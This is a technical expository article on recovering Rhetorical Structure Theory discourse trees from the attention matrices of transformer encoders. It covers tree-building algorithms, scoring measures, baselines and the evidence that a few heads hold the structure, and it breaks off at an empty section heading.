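# Rhetorical discourse structure in the attention heads of encoder transformers, and how far it is concentrated in a few heads

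## Discourse trees, attention heads and what "stored" can mean

Rhetorical Structure Theory (RST) is a linguistic theory of how the parts of a text fit together. It represents a document as a single tree, whose leaves are clause-like pieces of text and whose branches stand for relations such as cause, contrast or elaboration. Since 2021, computational linguists have built such trees from the attention heads of transformers, the neural networks behind modern language models. An attention head is a component that sets how much each word in a text draws on each other word. A model can have well over a hundred heads, and a few of them yield trees that partly match the ones human annotators draw, although no one had trained these models on discourse trees. Researchers sometimes describe the structure as "stored" in those heads. That word can mean at least three things, and the kinds of evidence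 for them differ.

### A text as a tree

Mann and Thompson (1988), in *Rhetorical Structure Theory*, proposed the theory as a method for describing natural texts, mainly through the relations between their parts. A short text is enough to show how it works:

> The museum closed early / because the heating had failed. / Visitors were given refunds, / which they could collect at the desk.

The slashes separate four elementary discourse units (EDUs), which become the leaves of the tree. An EDU is roughly a clause, but annotators need rules for unclear cases. *Annotation Guidelines for Rhetorical Structure* (Stede, Taboada and Das, 2017) treats a non-restrictive relative clause, like the one about the desk, as a separate EDU. It does not separate a clause that is the object of a verb, so "She said the museum was shut" is one EDU. Other projects split that sentence into two EDUs.

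The annotator then joins neighbouring units into larger spans. Most relations join a nucleus, the more central of the two spans, to a satellite, the more peripheral one. Some, such as Sequence and Contrast, are multinuclear and join spans of equal weight. In the RST site's *Definitions*, relations depend on the situations that the spans describe and on what the writer wants the reader to recognise. Volitional Cause, for instance, requires that the satellite could have led someone to perform the action in the nucleus, and that the nucleus matters more to the writer's purposes. This relation fits the first sentence, where the word "because" signals it. In the second sentence, the relative clause adds detail about the refunds, which is Elaboration. Volitional Result is the natural choice between the two sentences, since the early closing could have led the museum to pay visitors back. Nothing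 in the wording signals this link, so a reader has to infer it.

| Span | Nucleus | Satellite | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDUs 1–2 | 1 (closed early) | 2 (heating failed) | Volitional Cause |
| EDUs 3–4 | 3 (refunds) | 4 (at the desk) | Elaboration |
| EDUs 1–4 | 1–2 | 3–4 | Volitional Result |

This is a constituency tree, which groups neighbouring spans into larger ones. Without its labels, it is the bracketing ((1 2) (3 4)). A binary tree over *n* EDUs has *n* − 1 joins, so this one has three.

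Another reader might think the refunds are the point of the passage and make the second sentence the nucleus, with the closing as its Volitional Cause. A third might see only one event after another and choose Sequence. Stede and colleagues accept this variation. They define an RST analysis as a reader's reconstruction of the author's plan, and two readers may differ without either being wrong. All three readings of the museum text have the same brackets and differ only in nuclei and relations.

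A dependency tree drops the larger spans and attaches each EDU, except one root, directly to another EDU. Morey, Muller and Asher (2018), in *A Dependency Perspective on RST Discourse Parsing and Evaluation*, describe how to convert a tree of spans into a dependency tree. Each EDU is its own head, and a larger span takes the head of its leftmost nucleus. At each join, the head of the satellite attaches to the head of the nucleus. In the museum text, EDU 2 attaches to EDU 1, and EDU 4 attaches to EDU 3. The nucleus of the whole text is span 1–2, whose head is EDU 1, so EDU 3 attaches to EDU 1, which becomes the root.

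If the refunds are the main point, EDU 1 attaches to EDU 3 instead, and the root moves. The dependency tree therefore partly reflects nuclearity, which the bare brackets do not reflect at all. It does not capture every difference in nuclearity. For example, under the Sequence reading both sentences are nuclei and the rule picks the leftmost, which gives the same dependency tree as Volitional Result.

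The conversion also loses some bracketing. In "Because the heating had failed, / the museum closed early, / which annoyed the visitors," an annotator can join the first two clauses first or the last two first. Either way, the other clauses attach to the middle one, so the dependency tree is the same. Morey and colleagues show that this happens where an EDU has dependents on both sides, because a plain dependency tree does not record which attachment came first.

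Convention also affects how lists are converted. Direct conversion attaches the second and third items of a three-item list to the first. But most RST parsers work with binary trees, and lists are usually made binary by nesting them to the right. Conversion then attaches each item to the one before it. This technical choice can make the human-annotated reference trees look more like a plain chain of clauses than the original annotation does.

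### Attention heads and their matrices

A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, several attention heads move information between tokens in parallel, and a further step transforms each token's vector separately. In an encoder, the part of a transformer that reads a text, each token can receive information from the tokens before and after it. A decoder generates text one token at a time, so information can come only from earlier tokens.

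Each head computes three vectors for every token *i*: a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. The weight with which token *i* draws on token *j* is

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{l=1}^{m} \exp(q_i \cdot k_l / \sqrt{d})}$$

where *d* is the length of the query and key vectors and *m* is the number of tokens. The product of query and key gives a raw score for each pair. The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the weights for each token sum to 1. This operation is the softmax. Raw scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head's output for token *i* is the sum of all the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight.

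The attention matrix is the full table of these weights for one head and one text. If each word and punctuation mark counts as one token, the museum text has 23 tokens, and each head produces a 23-by-23 table. The table need not be symmetric, since "failed" may draw heavily on "closed" while "closed" draws hardly at all on "failed". A discourse tree for this text has only four leaves, so deriving a tree from the table requires first reducing it to four rows and four columns and then running a tree-building algorithm on the result.

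A head's attention matrix leaves out the value vectors, so two heads with identical matrices can pass on entirely different information. A tree built from the matrix depends only on which positions the head attends to, so it gives limited evidence of what the head does in the model.

### BERT, BART and fine-tuning

Most of the evidence comes from two models. BERT, which Google released in 2018, has only an encoder. Its smaller version, BERT-base, has 110 million parameters and 12 layers of 12 heads, so it produces 144 attention matrices for each text. BART, which Facebook released in 2019, has both an encoder and a decoder. BART-large has 406 million parameters in total, and its encoder has 12 layers of 16 heads, which produce 192 matrices. Huber and Carenini (2022), in *Towards Understanding Large-Scale Discourse Structures in Pre-Trained and Fine-Tuned Language Models*, built a tree from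 each of these encoder matrices and left BART's decoder for later work. BERT accepts at most 512 tokens at a time and BART 1,024, which makes it harder to test a theory about whole documents.

Such a model gains its general knowledge of language in pretraining, from large amounts of text without human labels. BERT learned to fill in masked words and to judge whether one passage followed another. BART learned to restore texts that had stretches blanked out and their sentences shuffled. Neither task involves a discourse tree, but tracking how sentences connect can help with both, so it would not be very surprising if something like discourse structure emerged.

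Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a particular task, usually with a much smaller labelled dataset. It normally adjusts all the weights, including those that produce queries and keys, so the attention matrices change too. The number and arrangement of the heads stay the same, so researchers can check whether, say, the fourth head of layer nine yields good trees both before and after fine-tuning. Huber and Carenini used published BERT models that others had fine-tuned for sentiment analysis and for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Their BART models were fine-tuned for summarization and question answering.

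In an earlier study, *Predicting Discourse Trees from Transformer-based Neural Summarizers*, Xiao, Huber and Carenini (2021) trained a different kind of model. In their summarizers, BERT turns each EDU into a single vector, and a small transformer then relates the EDUs to one another. The small transformer's attention matrices have one row per EDU from the start, and entry *A*<sub>ij</sub> measures how much EDU *i* relies on EDU *j*.

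### The annotated corpora

To judge any of these trees, researchers compare them with trees made by people. *Building a Discourse-Tagged Corpus in the Framework of Rhetorical Structure Theory*, by Carlson, Marcu and Okurowski, describes the standard collection, the RST Discourse Treebank (RST-DT). The treebank contains 385 *Wall Street Journal* articles with over 176,000 words and 21,789 EDUs, or about 57 EDUs per article. The shortest article has 31 words and the longest 2,124. More than a dozen people worked on it over a year, and a single document took from half an hour to several hours. They used 78 relations, which fall into 16 broader classes, plus some bookkeeping labels. For example, "same-unit" rejoins the two halves of a clause split by a parenthesis, so a few joins in the reference trees have no rhetorical meaning.

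Two annotators independently analysed 53 of the articles. Carlson and colleagues report their agreement as kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. Across six pairs of annotators, who shared 30 of those articles, kappa ranged from 0.78 to 0.93 for spans, from 0.69 to 0.88 for nuclearity and from 0.60 to 0.79 for relations. The annotators found it fairly easy to make decisions between clauses but extremely difficult to link large segments. This difficulty matters here because the links between large segments distinguish a document-level tree from a collection of sentence-level ones.

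*How much progress have we made on RST discourse parsing?* (Morey, Muller and Asher, 2017) gives a figure closer to the scores in the extraction studies. It scores one annotator's trees against the other's on the 53 articles, as if one of the two were a parser. Under the original Parseval measure, which counts only the joins above the level of the EDU, the annotators agreed on 78.7% of spans, 66.8% when nuclearity also had to match, and 55.0% when both nuclearity and relation had to match. The more common variant gives 88.3% for spans on the same articles, largely because it also counts the EDUs themselves. Scores under the two measures are therefore not comparable, and the practical ceiling for a machine-made tree under the original measure should be nearer 79% than 100%.

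News articles cover a narrow range of writing, so many studies add the Georgetown University Multilayer corpus (GUM), which grows with each release. Xiao and colleagues used 127 documents from eight domains, with an average of 107 EDUs per document, nearly twice the figure for RST-DT. Huber and Carenini used version 7.3, which has 168 documents in 12 genres. Version 12, announced in March 2026 (Zeldes, 2026, *GUM Corpus V12*), has 291,056 tokens. GUM's repository now lists 24 written and spoken text types, including courtroom transcripts, podcasts and fiction. The basic RST trees come from a university course, according to GUM's wiki, and the project adds further annotation afterwards.

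Huber and Carenini's test sets contained only 38 articles from RST-DT and 20 documents from GUM, so a difference of a point or two between heads deserves little weight.

### Three claims in one word

Huber and Carenini ask how far RST-style information is "stored as latent trees in encoder self-attention matrices". At its weakest, "stored" could mean only that a procedure can recover a tree close to the human one from a head's attention matrix. Testing even this claim requires a baseline, because a tree-building algorithm returns a tree whatever numbers it receives. The museum text has four EDUs, which allow only five binary trees, so noise would produce the right brackets about one time in five if every tree were equally likely. Longer documents allow vastly more trees, but an algorithm can still favour shapes that are common in human trees. A recovered tree is therefore evidence about the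 trained head only if it matches the human tree better than trees produced without that head, whether by the same algorithm or by a trivial rule.

Discourse structure is concentrated if only a few heads yield good trees. Finding one good head among 144 does not establish this, since the other 143 may be nearly as good. Testing for concentration requires the scores of all the heads, and it helps to know whether the best heads yield the same tree.

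The claim about use is that the model relies on these heads, and on the discourse structure in them, when it summarizes a text or answers a question. To test this directly, a researcher has to remove a head or change its values and see whether the output changes in a way that depends on discourse. Huber and Carenini did neither, so their results help show whether discourse structure can be recovered from the heads and how concentrated it is, but leave open whether the model uses it.

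Use does not follow from the other two. For example, a head might attend mostly to nearby words because that helps the model with grammar. Since neighbouring clauses are often related, the head's attention matrix could yield a fairly good discourse tree that the model never uses. A model might also depend on discourse information that is in its token vectors but never appears as a pattern of weights between pairs of tokens. Its attention matrices would then yield poor trees even though it uses discourse.

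The extraction studies test all three claims against less than a full RST analysis. Xiao and colleagues' constituency trees contain only brackets, while their dependency trees partly reflect nuclearity. Huber and Carenini likewise leave relation labels to future work. A head could therefore score perfectly on these tests without distinguishing a cause from a concession. If the museum had closed early "although the heating was working", the relation would be Concession instead of Volitional Cause, but the same tree would still get full marks.

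There are three competing explanations for the results. The first is that pretraining produces real discourse structure in a small set of heads, and fine-tuning largely preserves it there. The second, more sceptical explanation is that the trees mostly reflect the order of the text and the biases of the tree-building algorithm, since related clauses tend to be adjacent anyway. The third is that discourse information is in the hidden states, the token vectors that pass from layer to layer, and is spread too widely for any one head's attention matrix to show more than part of it.

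## How a discourse tree is built from one attention matrix

All three explanations concern trees built by the same kind of procedure. The published descriptions don't fully specify a few steps, and some of those steps can change the tree.

### From tokens to EDUs

Huber and Carenini start from a text already divided into EDUs and split it into the model's own tokens. If the text fits within the model's limit, a single pass gives the whole attention matrix for every head. For a longer text, they slide a window of 512 tokens for BERT, or 1,024 for BART, along the text one token at a time. A text of *m* tokens gives *m* − *t* + 1 windows of *t* tokens each. A 700-token text therefore gives BERT 700 − 512 + 1 = 189 windows, each with its own 512-by-512 matrix, while BART processes it in a single pass.

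To combine the windows, Huber and Carenini add up the weights that a head gives to each pair of tokens, which fills a 700-by-700 table. A second table of the same size counts how many windows contributed to each cell. Dividing the first table by the second gives the average weight for each pair. Without this division, pairs in the middle of the text would have much larger totals than the rest, because the first token appears in only one window and tokens 189 to 512 appear in all 189. The averages are still based on unequal evidence, since a pair in the middle is averaged over up to 189 windows, each with slightly different surrounding text, while a pair at the edge may appear in only one.

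Tokens that are 512 or more positions apart never share a BERT window, so the model produces no attention weight between them. In the 700-token text, this affects about 7% of all pairs. The longest RST-DT article has 2,124 words, and therefore at least as many tokens, so more than half of its pairs have no weight. The problem also affects less extreme cases, since the GUM documents that Xiao and colleagues used averaged 874 words.

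Huber and Carenini do not state what value these empty cells receive. The sum and the count are both zero there, so their ratio is undefined and an implementation has to choose a value. Filling in zeros amounts to assuming that distant parts of a text are unrelated. A dependency tree would then hardly ever link the end of a long article directly to its beginning, whatever the model had learned about the two.

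The next step averages the attention weights between tokens into scores between EDUs. In the museum text, the first EDU ("The museum closed early") has four tokens and the second ("because the heating had failed.") has six, counting the full stop. The attention from the first to the second therefore fills a block of 24 cells, as does the attention in the other direction. The mean of each block is the score between the two EDUs in that direction. Averaging every block reduces the text's 529 token weights to 16 EDU scores.

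Taking a mean can make a head that links clauses through one or two key words look weaker than a head that spreads its attention over whole clauses. It also makes long EDUs look less connected than short ones. If "failed" gives 0.6 of its attention to "closed" and every other weight in the block is zero, the EDU score is only 0.6 / 24 = 0.025. If the first EDU had twelve tokens instead of four, the same link would score a third of that.

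The summarizers of Xiao and colleagues produce matrices with one row per EDU from the start, so these steps are unnecessary for them. They can also take documents of any length. The remaining steps are the same in both studies, since Huber and Carenini adopted them from the earlier work.

### Constituency trees

A 57-EDU article, about average for RST-DT, has roughly 7 × 10<sup>30</sup> possible binary trees, too many to score one by one. The Cocke-Kasami-Younger (CKY) algorithm instead finds the best tree for every short span first and reuses the results for longer spans. For 57 EDUs, it compares only about 31,000 ways of splitting a span in two.

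Let *A*<sub>ij</sub> be the attention that EDU *i* pays to EDU *j*, and let *S*(*i*, *j*) be the score of the best tree covering EDUs *i* to *j*. A division after EDU *k* splits this span into a left part *L* and a right part *R*. Write *ā*(*L*, *R*) for the average attention that the EDUs in *L* pay to those in *R*. In this notation, the recurrence that Xiao and colleagues print is

$$\begin{aligned} S(i,i) &= \sum_{l=1}^{n} A_{li} \\ S(i,j) &= \max_{i \le k < j} \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\, S(i,k) + S(k+1,j) + \bar{a}(L,R) + \bar{a}(R,L) \,\right] \end{aligned}$$

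The top line gives the score of a single EDU, which is the total attention it receives. The bottom line covers every point *k* where a span could be split. For each split, it adds the scores of the left and right parts to the average attention between them in both directions. The algorithm keeps the best split for each span and, after scoring the whole text, reconstructs the tree from those splits.

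EDUs with high mutual attention are meant to join low in the tree, but the printed formula does not reliably achieve this. It divides the whole sum by two, including the scores of the parts, so everything below a join loses half its weight at each level. With only three EDUs, the mutual scores cancel out, and the formula splits off whichever of the two outer EDUs receives more attention from the text. The accompanying description suggests a different reading, in which the algorithm adds the scores of the two parts in full and halves only the two averages. Under that reading, the attention that each EDU receives adds the same constant to every tree's score, so it does not affect which tree is chosen, and three EDUs group as intended. Anyone who reimplements the method has to choose between the two readings.

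The choice makes no difference in the following example. Suppose that one head gives the museum text these scores, equal in both directions, and that no EDU attends to itself:

| Pair of EDUs | 1–2 | 1–3 | 1–4 | 2–3 | 2–4 | 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.40 |

Under the reading that halves only the averages, joining 1 with 2 adds 0.40 to the total, and so does joining 3 with 4. Joining the two pairs adds the mean of the four scores between them, (0.20 + 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.05) / 4 = 0.10, so the tree ((1 2) (3 4)) totals 0.90. The next-best tree, (((1 2) 3) 4), totals 0.40 + 0.15 + 0.17 = 0.72. The tree ((1 2) (3 4)), which matches the human bracketing of the museum text, also has the highest total under the formula as printed, with 1.10 against 0.97 for the best tree that divides the text anywhere else.

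### Dependency trees

For a dependency tree, the score for attaching EDU *j* to EDU *i* is *A*<sub>ji</sub>, the attention from *j* to *i*. An EDU should therefore attach to the EDU it attends to most, as long as the result is a tree. Xiao and colleagues use two algorithms to find the tree, which differ in whether arcs drawn above the text may cross.

The Eisner algorithm, which Jason Eisner published in 1996, allows no crossing arcs. Like CKY, it works from short stretches of text to long ones, but every partial tree that it stores has its head at the left or right end of the stretch. It also records whether the partial tree is complete. In an incomplete one, an arc links the two end EDUs, but the dependent may still gain dependents of its own further out. Write *w*(*i* → *j*) for the score of attaching *j* to *i*, *I* for the best incomplete tree and *C* for the best complete one, with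 an arrow pointing away from the head. For a head at the left end,

$$I^{\rightarrow}_{ij} = w(i \rightarrow j) + \max_{i \le k < j}\left(C^{\rightarrow}_{ik} + C^{\leftarrow}_{(k+1)j}\right)$$

$$C^{\rightarrow}_{ij} = \max_{i < k \le j}\left(I^{\rightarrow}_{ik} + C^{\rightarrow}_{kj}\right)$$

and the case with the head at the right end is the mirror image. A single EDU scores zero. The top equation draws a new arc from *i* to *j* over two complete trees that lie side by side beneath it. The bottom one picks *k*, the furthest direct dependent of *i*, and hangs everything beyond *k* under it. Because nothing can attach across the boundary of a finished stretch, no two arcs can cross.

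With EDU 1 as the root of the museum text, the last step has three options for the furthest direct dependent of EDU 1. If it is EDU 2, the best tree is the chain 1 → 2 → 3 → 4, which scores 0.40 + 0.10 + 0.40 = 0.90. If it is EDU 3, the best tree has the arcs 1 → 2, 1 → 3 and 3 → 4 and scores 1.00. If it is EDU 4, the best score is 0.85. The algorithm picks the second tree, which has the highest score and matches the dependency tree from the human analysis.

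If the head linked the broken heating more strongly to the refunds, raising the score between EDUs 2 and 3 from 0.10 to 0.30, the chain would score 1.10 and beat the previous winner, which would stay at 1.00. The constituency tree would not change. Its top join averages over four pairs, so the extra 0.20 would raise that join by only 0.05, and ((1 2) (3 4)) would still win by 0.95 to 0.82. One attention matrix can thus yield the right constituency tree and a wrong dependency tree, because CKY uses attention between whole blocks of text, while a single strong pair can change the dependency tree.

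The Chu-Liu-Edmonds algorithm allows arcs to cross. In Xiao and colleagues' version, the EDU that receives the most attention becomes the root, and every other EDU provisionally attaches to the EDU it attends to most. If these attachments form a loop, the algorithm treats the loop as a single unit, attaches it to the rest of the text in the way that loses the least total attention, and drops the arc in the loop that the new arc replaces.

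In the original museum scores, EDU 3 receives the most attention, 0.70 in total, and becomes the root. EDU 4 attaches to it. EDUs 1 and 2 each score highest with the other as parent, which makes a loop. Attaching EDU 1 to EDU 3 instead lowers the total score by 0.40 − 0.20 = 0.20, while attaching EDU 2 to EDU 3 lowers it by 0.30, so the algorithm attaches EDU 1 to EDU 3. The resulting tree has the same three links as the Eisner tree, but its root is the clause about refunds, which matches the reading in which the refunds are the point of the passage.

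Crossing arcs can make sense in some texts. If someone asks two questions in a row and then receives two answers in the same order, the arcs linking each answer to its question cross. In RST-DT, however, annotators may join only neighbouring spans, as Morey and colleagues note. Dependency trees converted from these annotations have no crossing arcs, so when Chu-Liu-Edmonds draws two arcs that cross, at least one must count as an error.

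Banning crossing arcs does not always help. *Biaffine Discourse Dependency Parsing* (Fu, 2022) compared Eisner, which bans them, with Chu-Liu-Edmonds, which allows them, in a parser trained on annotated trees from a corpus that permits crossing. Chu-Liu-Edmonds produced deeper trees and scored better. On attention matrices, Xiao and colleagues found that Eisner generally scored higher, but Chu-Liu-Edmonds gained more over its own baseline of trees built from random numbers. The extra depth did not help in that study. On RST-DT, the Chu-Liu-Edmonds trees from one summarizer's best head averaged 26 levels, against 8 for the human trees.

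Xiao and colleagues suggest that Chu-Liu-Edmonds benefits from global information, whereas CKY and Eisner use only local information at the lower levels. This explanation is doubtful, because CKY and Eisner both return the highest-scoring tree of all those they are allowed to build. They do work from the bottom up, but they keep the best partial tree for every span of text and don't select which ones to use until they reach the whole text.

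### Which way the arcs point

The museum example fixed EDU 1 as the root for the Eisner algorithm. Xiao and colleagues state a root rule only for Chu-Liu-Edmonds, and Huber and Carenini refer readers to that earlier work for the details of Eisner. Implementations often add an artificial root before the first EDU, and the algorithm selects which real EDU attaches to it. Others fix the first EDU as the root, which suits news articles that open with their main point.

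The rule matters more if the scores are the same in both directions, but it is unclear whether Huber and Carenini's scores are. They describe the EDU score as an average of "bidirectional" attention. In their worked example, the block of weights from the first EDU to the third and the block from the third to the first both go into the cell [0, 2]. Taken literally, this merges the two directions into one score. If the second block was meant to go into [2, 0], each direction has its own score.

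Symmetric scores would not affect CKY, which adds the two directions anyway. For Eisner, they would show which EDUs belong together but not which one depends on the other. A chain running forwards from the first EDU would get the same total as one running backwards from the last, and only the root rule could separate them. By Xiao and colleagues' count, 53% of the attachments in RST-DT are between adjacent EDUs. On Huber and Carenini's test articles, attaching every EDU to the one before it matches the human trees 40.4% of the time, compared with only 12.7% for attaching every EDU to the one after it. A root rule that favours the start of a text could therefore contribute a good deal to a head's score, independently of the head's attention.

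### Scoring the trees

For dependency trees, both studies report the unlabelled attachment score (UAS), the share of EDUs attached to the correct EDU. In the museum text, the chain attaches EDUs 2 and 4 correctly but attaches EDU 3 to EDU 2 instead of EDU 1, so its UAS is two out of three. Evaluators who also count the choice of root would score it three out of four.

Constituency scores compare spans. The original Parseval measure checks whether each join in the extracted tree has a counterpart in the human tree that covers exactly the same EDUs. Of the *n* − 1 joins, the one that covers the whole text always matches. If a procedure returned (((1 2) 3) 4) for the museum text, it would get the spans 1–2 and 1–4 right and the span 1–3 wrong, and score 67%.

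RST Parseval, the usual measure in research on discourse parsing, leaves out the top join and counts the single EDUs as spans. This gives (*n* − 2) + *n* = 2*n* − 2 spans. When both trees use the same EDUs, all *n* single-EDU spans match automatically. If *c* of the *n* − 1 joins match under the original measure, then RST Parseval finds *c* − 1 matching joins and *n* matching EDUs, so

$$\text{RST Parseval} = \frac{(c - 1) + n}{2n - 2} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{c}{n - 1}\right)$$

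In percentages, the new score is (100 + original) / 2. The tree that scored 67% now scores 83%, and even a tree that matched only the top join would score above 50%.

The replication study by Morey and colleagues supports the formula. One parser scores 65.1 for spans on the original measure and 82.6 on RST Parseval, as the formula predicts. Human annotators score 78.7 on the original measure and 88.3 on RST Parseval, slightly below the predicted 89.4. The two annotators did not always divide the text into the same EDUs, so even their single-EDU spans could differ.

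The same conversion reconciles the two extraction studies. Huber and Carenini include two of the earlier summarizers as baselines, one trained on CNN and Daily Mail articles and the other on the *New York Times*. On RST-DT these score 21.4 and 24.0 by the original measure, equivalent to 60.7 and 62.0 on RST Parseval. Xiao and colleagues had reported between 60.3 and 60.8 for the first two layers of the CNN and Daily Mail model, and 62.4 and 62.2 for those of the *New York Times* model. The results are close even though Xiao and colleagues list all 385 articles as their test data and Huber and Carenini used 38. A score of 61 from the earlier study can therefore look much better than a BERT score in the thirties from the later one, even though it represents a worse tree.

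Averaging across documents can also distort comparisons. An evaluator can pool the spans of all documents and compute one score (micro-averaging), or score each document separately and take the mean (macro-averaging), which gives a short article as much weight as a long one. Morey and colleagues found that one parser's RST Parseval score for spans was 79.7 with micro-averaging and 83.6 with macro-averaging. Published studies had mixed the two methods, which accounted for much of the field's apparent progress. Neural parsers seemed to cut errors on fully labelled trees by 51%, but the reduction was at most 16% under a uniform evaluation.

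### The baselines

The simplest baselines ignore the words of the text and always return the same shape. For the museum text they give:

| Baseline | Tree for four EDUs | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Right-branching | (1 (2 (3 4))) | 2 of 3 joins |
| Left-branching | (((1 2) 3) 4) | 2 of 3 joins |
| Chain | 1 → 2 → 3 → 4 | 2 of 3 attachments |
| Inverse chain | 4 → 3 → 2 → 1 | 0 of 3 attachments |

Right-branching and the chain do equally well on a text this short, but the chain scores higher on full-length articles. Every span in a right-branching tree runs to the last EDU of the document, and human trees contain few such spans because most of their joins cover a sentence or a paragraph somewhere in the middle. The chain only links each EDU to its predecessor, which is often correct. On RST-DT, right-branching therefore gets only about 9% of spans right, while the chain gets 40% of attachments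 right. So an extracted constituency tree can beat its baseline easily, but the same head's dependency tree has a much higher baseline to beat.

In *Discourse Structure Extraction from Pre-Trained and Fine-Tuned Language Models in Dialogues*, Li, Huber and colleagues (2023) applied the Eisner algorithm to each of BART's 192 encoder matrices and called the chain baseline LAST. The human annotations they used follow Segmented Discourse Representation Theory, which allows a discourse to form a graph. For example, one remark can respond to two earlier ones that both answer the same question. Li and colleagues simplified these graphs to trees. A tree allows each EDU only one head, so it must drop one of the two links to the final remark, even if the attention matrix clearly shows both.

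Random baselines measure how much of a score comes from the tree-building algorithm. Xiao and colleagues fill a matrix with random numbers, run the algorithm on it and average the results over ten runs. For RST-DT, random matrices give a UAS of 1.7% with Chu-Liu-Edmonds, as expected if each of 57 EDUs picked its head at random from the other 56. They give 11.2% with Eisner, which bans crossing arcs and so forces many EDUs to attach to a neighbour. Xiao and colleagues also tested versions that must finish each sentence before linking it to another, which raises the random scores much further.

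Huber and Carenini use a different random baseline. They run the full procedure on a transformer with the same architecture as BERT or BART, but with its weights left at their random starting values. This control keeps the division into tokens, the sliding windows, the softmax and the averaging into EDUs, and omits only the training. They also report the score of the random model's best head, chosen in the same way as the trained model's. This is a fairer comparison than an average over random matrices, because the best of 144 or 192 noisy scores will be above average by luck alone.

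## The view that a few heads hold the structure

### Precedents in syntax

The idea that a few heads could hold discourse structure comes from research on grammar. A syntactic dependency tree links the words of a sentence much as a discourse dependency tree links EDUs, so the same methods can extract either one. Raganato and Tiedemann (2018), in *An Analysis of Encoder Representations in Transformer-Based Machine Translation*, trained transformers to translate English into seven languages and used the Chu-Liu-Edmonds algorithm to extract trees from each of the 48 encoder heads in every model. Each layer had at least one head whose trees were far better than the random baseline of 10.1%. But linking every word to the next one scored 35.1%, and only the best head of the English–Chinese model, at 38.9%, beat that by more than a percentage point.

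Heads do much better when tested on one grammatical relation at a time. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) checked whether the word that each word attended to most was the right one. One BERT head linked direct objects to their verbs 86.8% of the time, compared with 40.0% for the best fixed-distance rule. Another linked 65% of repeated mentions of a person or thing to an earlier mention, 13 points more than simple word matching. Such links can cross sentence boundaries, so this head is the closest precedent for discourse. No head did well on syntax as a whole, and the best one scored 34.5% against a baseline of 26.3%.

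*From Balustrades to Pierre Vinken* (Mareček and Rosa, 2019) suggests that more than a few heads may be involved. In translation encoders with 96 heads, Mareček and Rosa often saw a run of neighbouring tokens all attending to the same token. They treated each run as a possible phrase and built phrase trees from the runs. They then added heads one at a time, always taking the one that improved the trees most, and kept the best combination. It contained between 18 and 32 heads, depending on the language pair, or about a fifth to a third of the total. They warn that the gains from this selection are probably inflated, because they chose the heads by comparing the trees with reference parses.

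In *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019) ran the most direct test of whether one head can parse a whole sentence. They examined all 384 heads of BERT-large and of RoBERTa, a similar model trained for longer. Some heads tracked a single relation well, but none parsed whole sentences well. Even when the tree-building algorithm was given the correct root, its trees were only slightly better than a right-branching baseline that was not given the root. Adverbial clauses, such as "because the heating had failed", are particularly relevant here because they are usually EDUs. BERT's best head for linking these clauses to the rest of the sentence was right only 27% of the time, while its best head for objects was right 86% of the time.

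The claim about discourse therefore goes further than the syntactic findings behind it. A head that yields a good tree for a whole document would be a generalist, and Htut and colleagues looked for a generalist head for sentence syntax and did not find one.

### One head in a summarizer

Xiao and colleagues had good reason to look for such a head in summarizers. An extractive summarizer copies out the most important parts of a text, which nuclearity should help to identify. In the 1990s, Daniel Marcu produced summaries by following the nuclei of an RST tree. In 2020, Xiao and colleagues replaced a summarizer's learned attention with fixed attention based on discourse trees, and the summarizer still performed competitively. They then asked whether a summarizer that learned its own attention would develop similar attention patterns.

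They trained six summarizers, three on CNN and Daily Mail articles and three on the *New York Times*. The smallest had two layers with one head each, and the largest had six layers with eight heads each. Besides RST-DT and GUM, they tested the trees on Instruction-DT, a collection of 176 home-repair texts. RST-DT contains news, like the training articles, so the other two treebanks show whether the results carry over to other kinds of text.

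Their first experiment averaged the attention matrices of all the heads in a layer and built a tree from the result. These are the UAS percentages on GUM with the Chu-Liu-Edmonds algorithm, where random matrices score about 1%:

| Training articles | Layers | Heads per layer | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail | 2 | 1 | 19.5 | 0.7 |
| CNN and Daily Mail | 2 | 8 | 18.0 | 2.9 |
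| CNN and Daily Mail | 6 | 8 | 4.0 | 13.1 |
| *New York Times* | 2 | 1 | 2.9 | 9.8 |
| *New York Times* | 2 | 8 | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| *New York Times* | 6 | 8 | 10.7 | 8.2 |

The smallest CNN and Daily Mail model, which has only two heads, is the simplest case of concentration. One head yields nearly a fifth of the correct attachments, while the other does no better than random numbers. Extra heads barely improved the summaries. The model with two heads scored 40.9 on ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with a reference summary, and the model with 48 heads scored 41.0.

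Xiao and colleagues then scored each of those 48 heads separately, again with Chu-Liu-Edmonds. The second head of the second layer was the best on all three treebanks. It reached 34.53% on GUM, which they compare with 19.51% for averaged attention. The second figure seems to be a mistake, because their detailed results give 13.14% as the average for this model's second layer on GUM. They list 19.51% for the same layer, but on Instruction-DT and with the Eisner algorithm. The two-head model's 19.50% on GUM is also very close. The correction helps their case, since it increases the head's lead over its layer's average from 15 points to 21.

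Some of that lead comes from averaging. If one head gives 0.4 of an EDU's attention to the correct parent and another gives 0.9 to the wrong one, the wrong parent gets the higher average, because a head that concentrates its attention on a few EDUs outweighs one that spreads it. A layer with a poor average can therefore still contain a good head. This may also explain why Xiao and colleagues suggest, based on layer averages, that deeper models spread discourse information across layers, yet find one dominant head in a six-layer model when they look at heads individually.

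The same head came first on news, repair instructions and GUM's mixture of genres, which is probably the best evidence that its lead is real. Luck is a more obvious worry, since the best of 48 scores will be high partly by chance. But picking the head using only the *Wall Street Journal* articles would have given the same 34.53% on GUM.

UAS measures the accuracy of one tree, so the best head's score doesn't establish Xiao and colleagues' claim that it captures "the vast majority of discourse information". Scores from different heads don't add up to a total that one head could have a share of, and two heads with equal scores might get different attachments right. The per-head results also cover only dependency trees from one algorithm. Xiao and colleagues chose dependency trees because the constituency trees had improved much less on random ones. They add that the best head stands out most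 when the algorithm can ignore sentence boundaries. Part of its advantage may therefore be that its attention reflects those boundaries, which the constrained algorithm is given.

### What the leading head gets right

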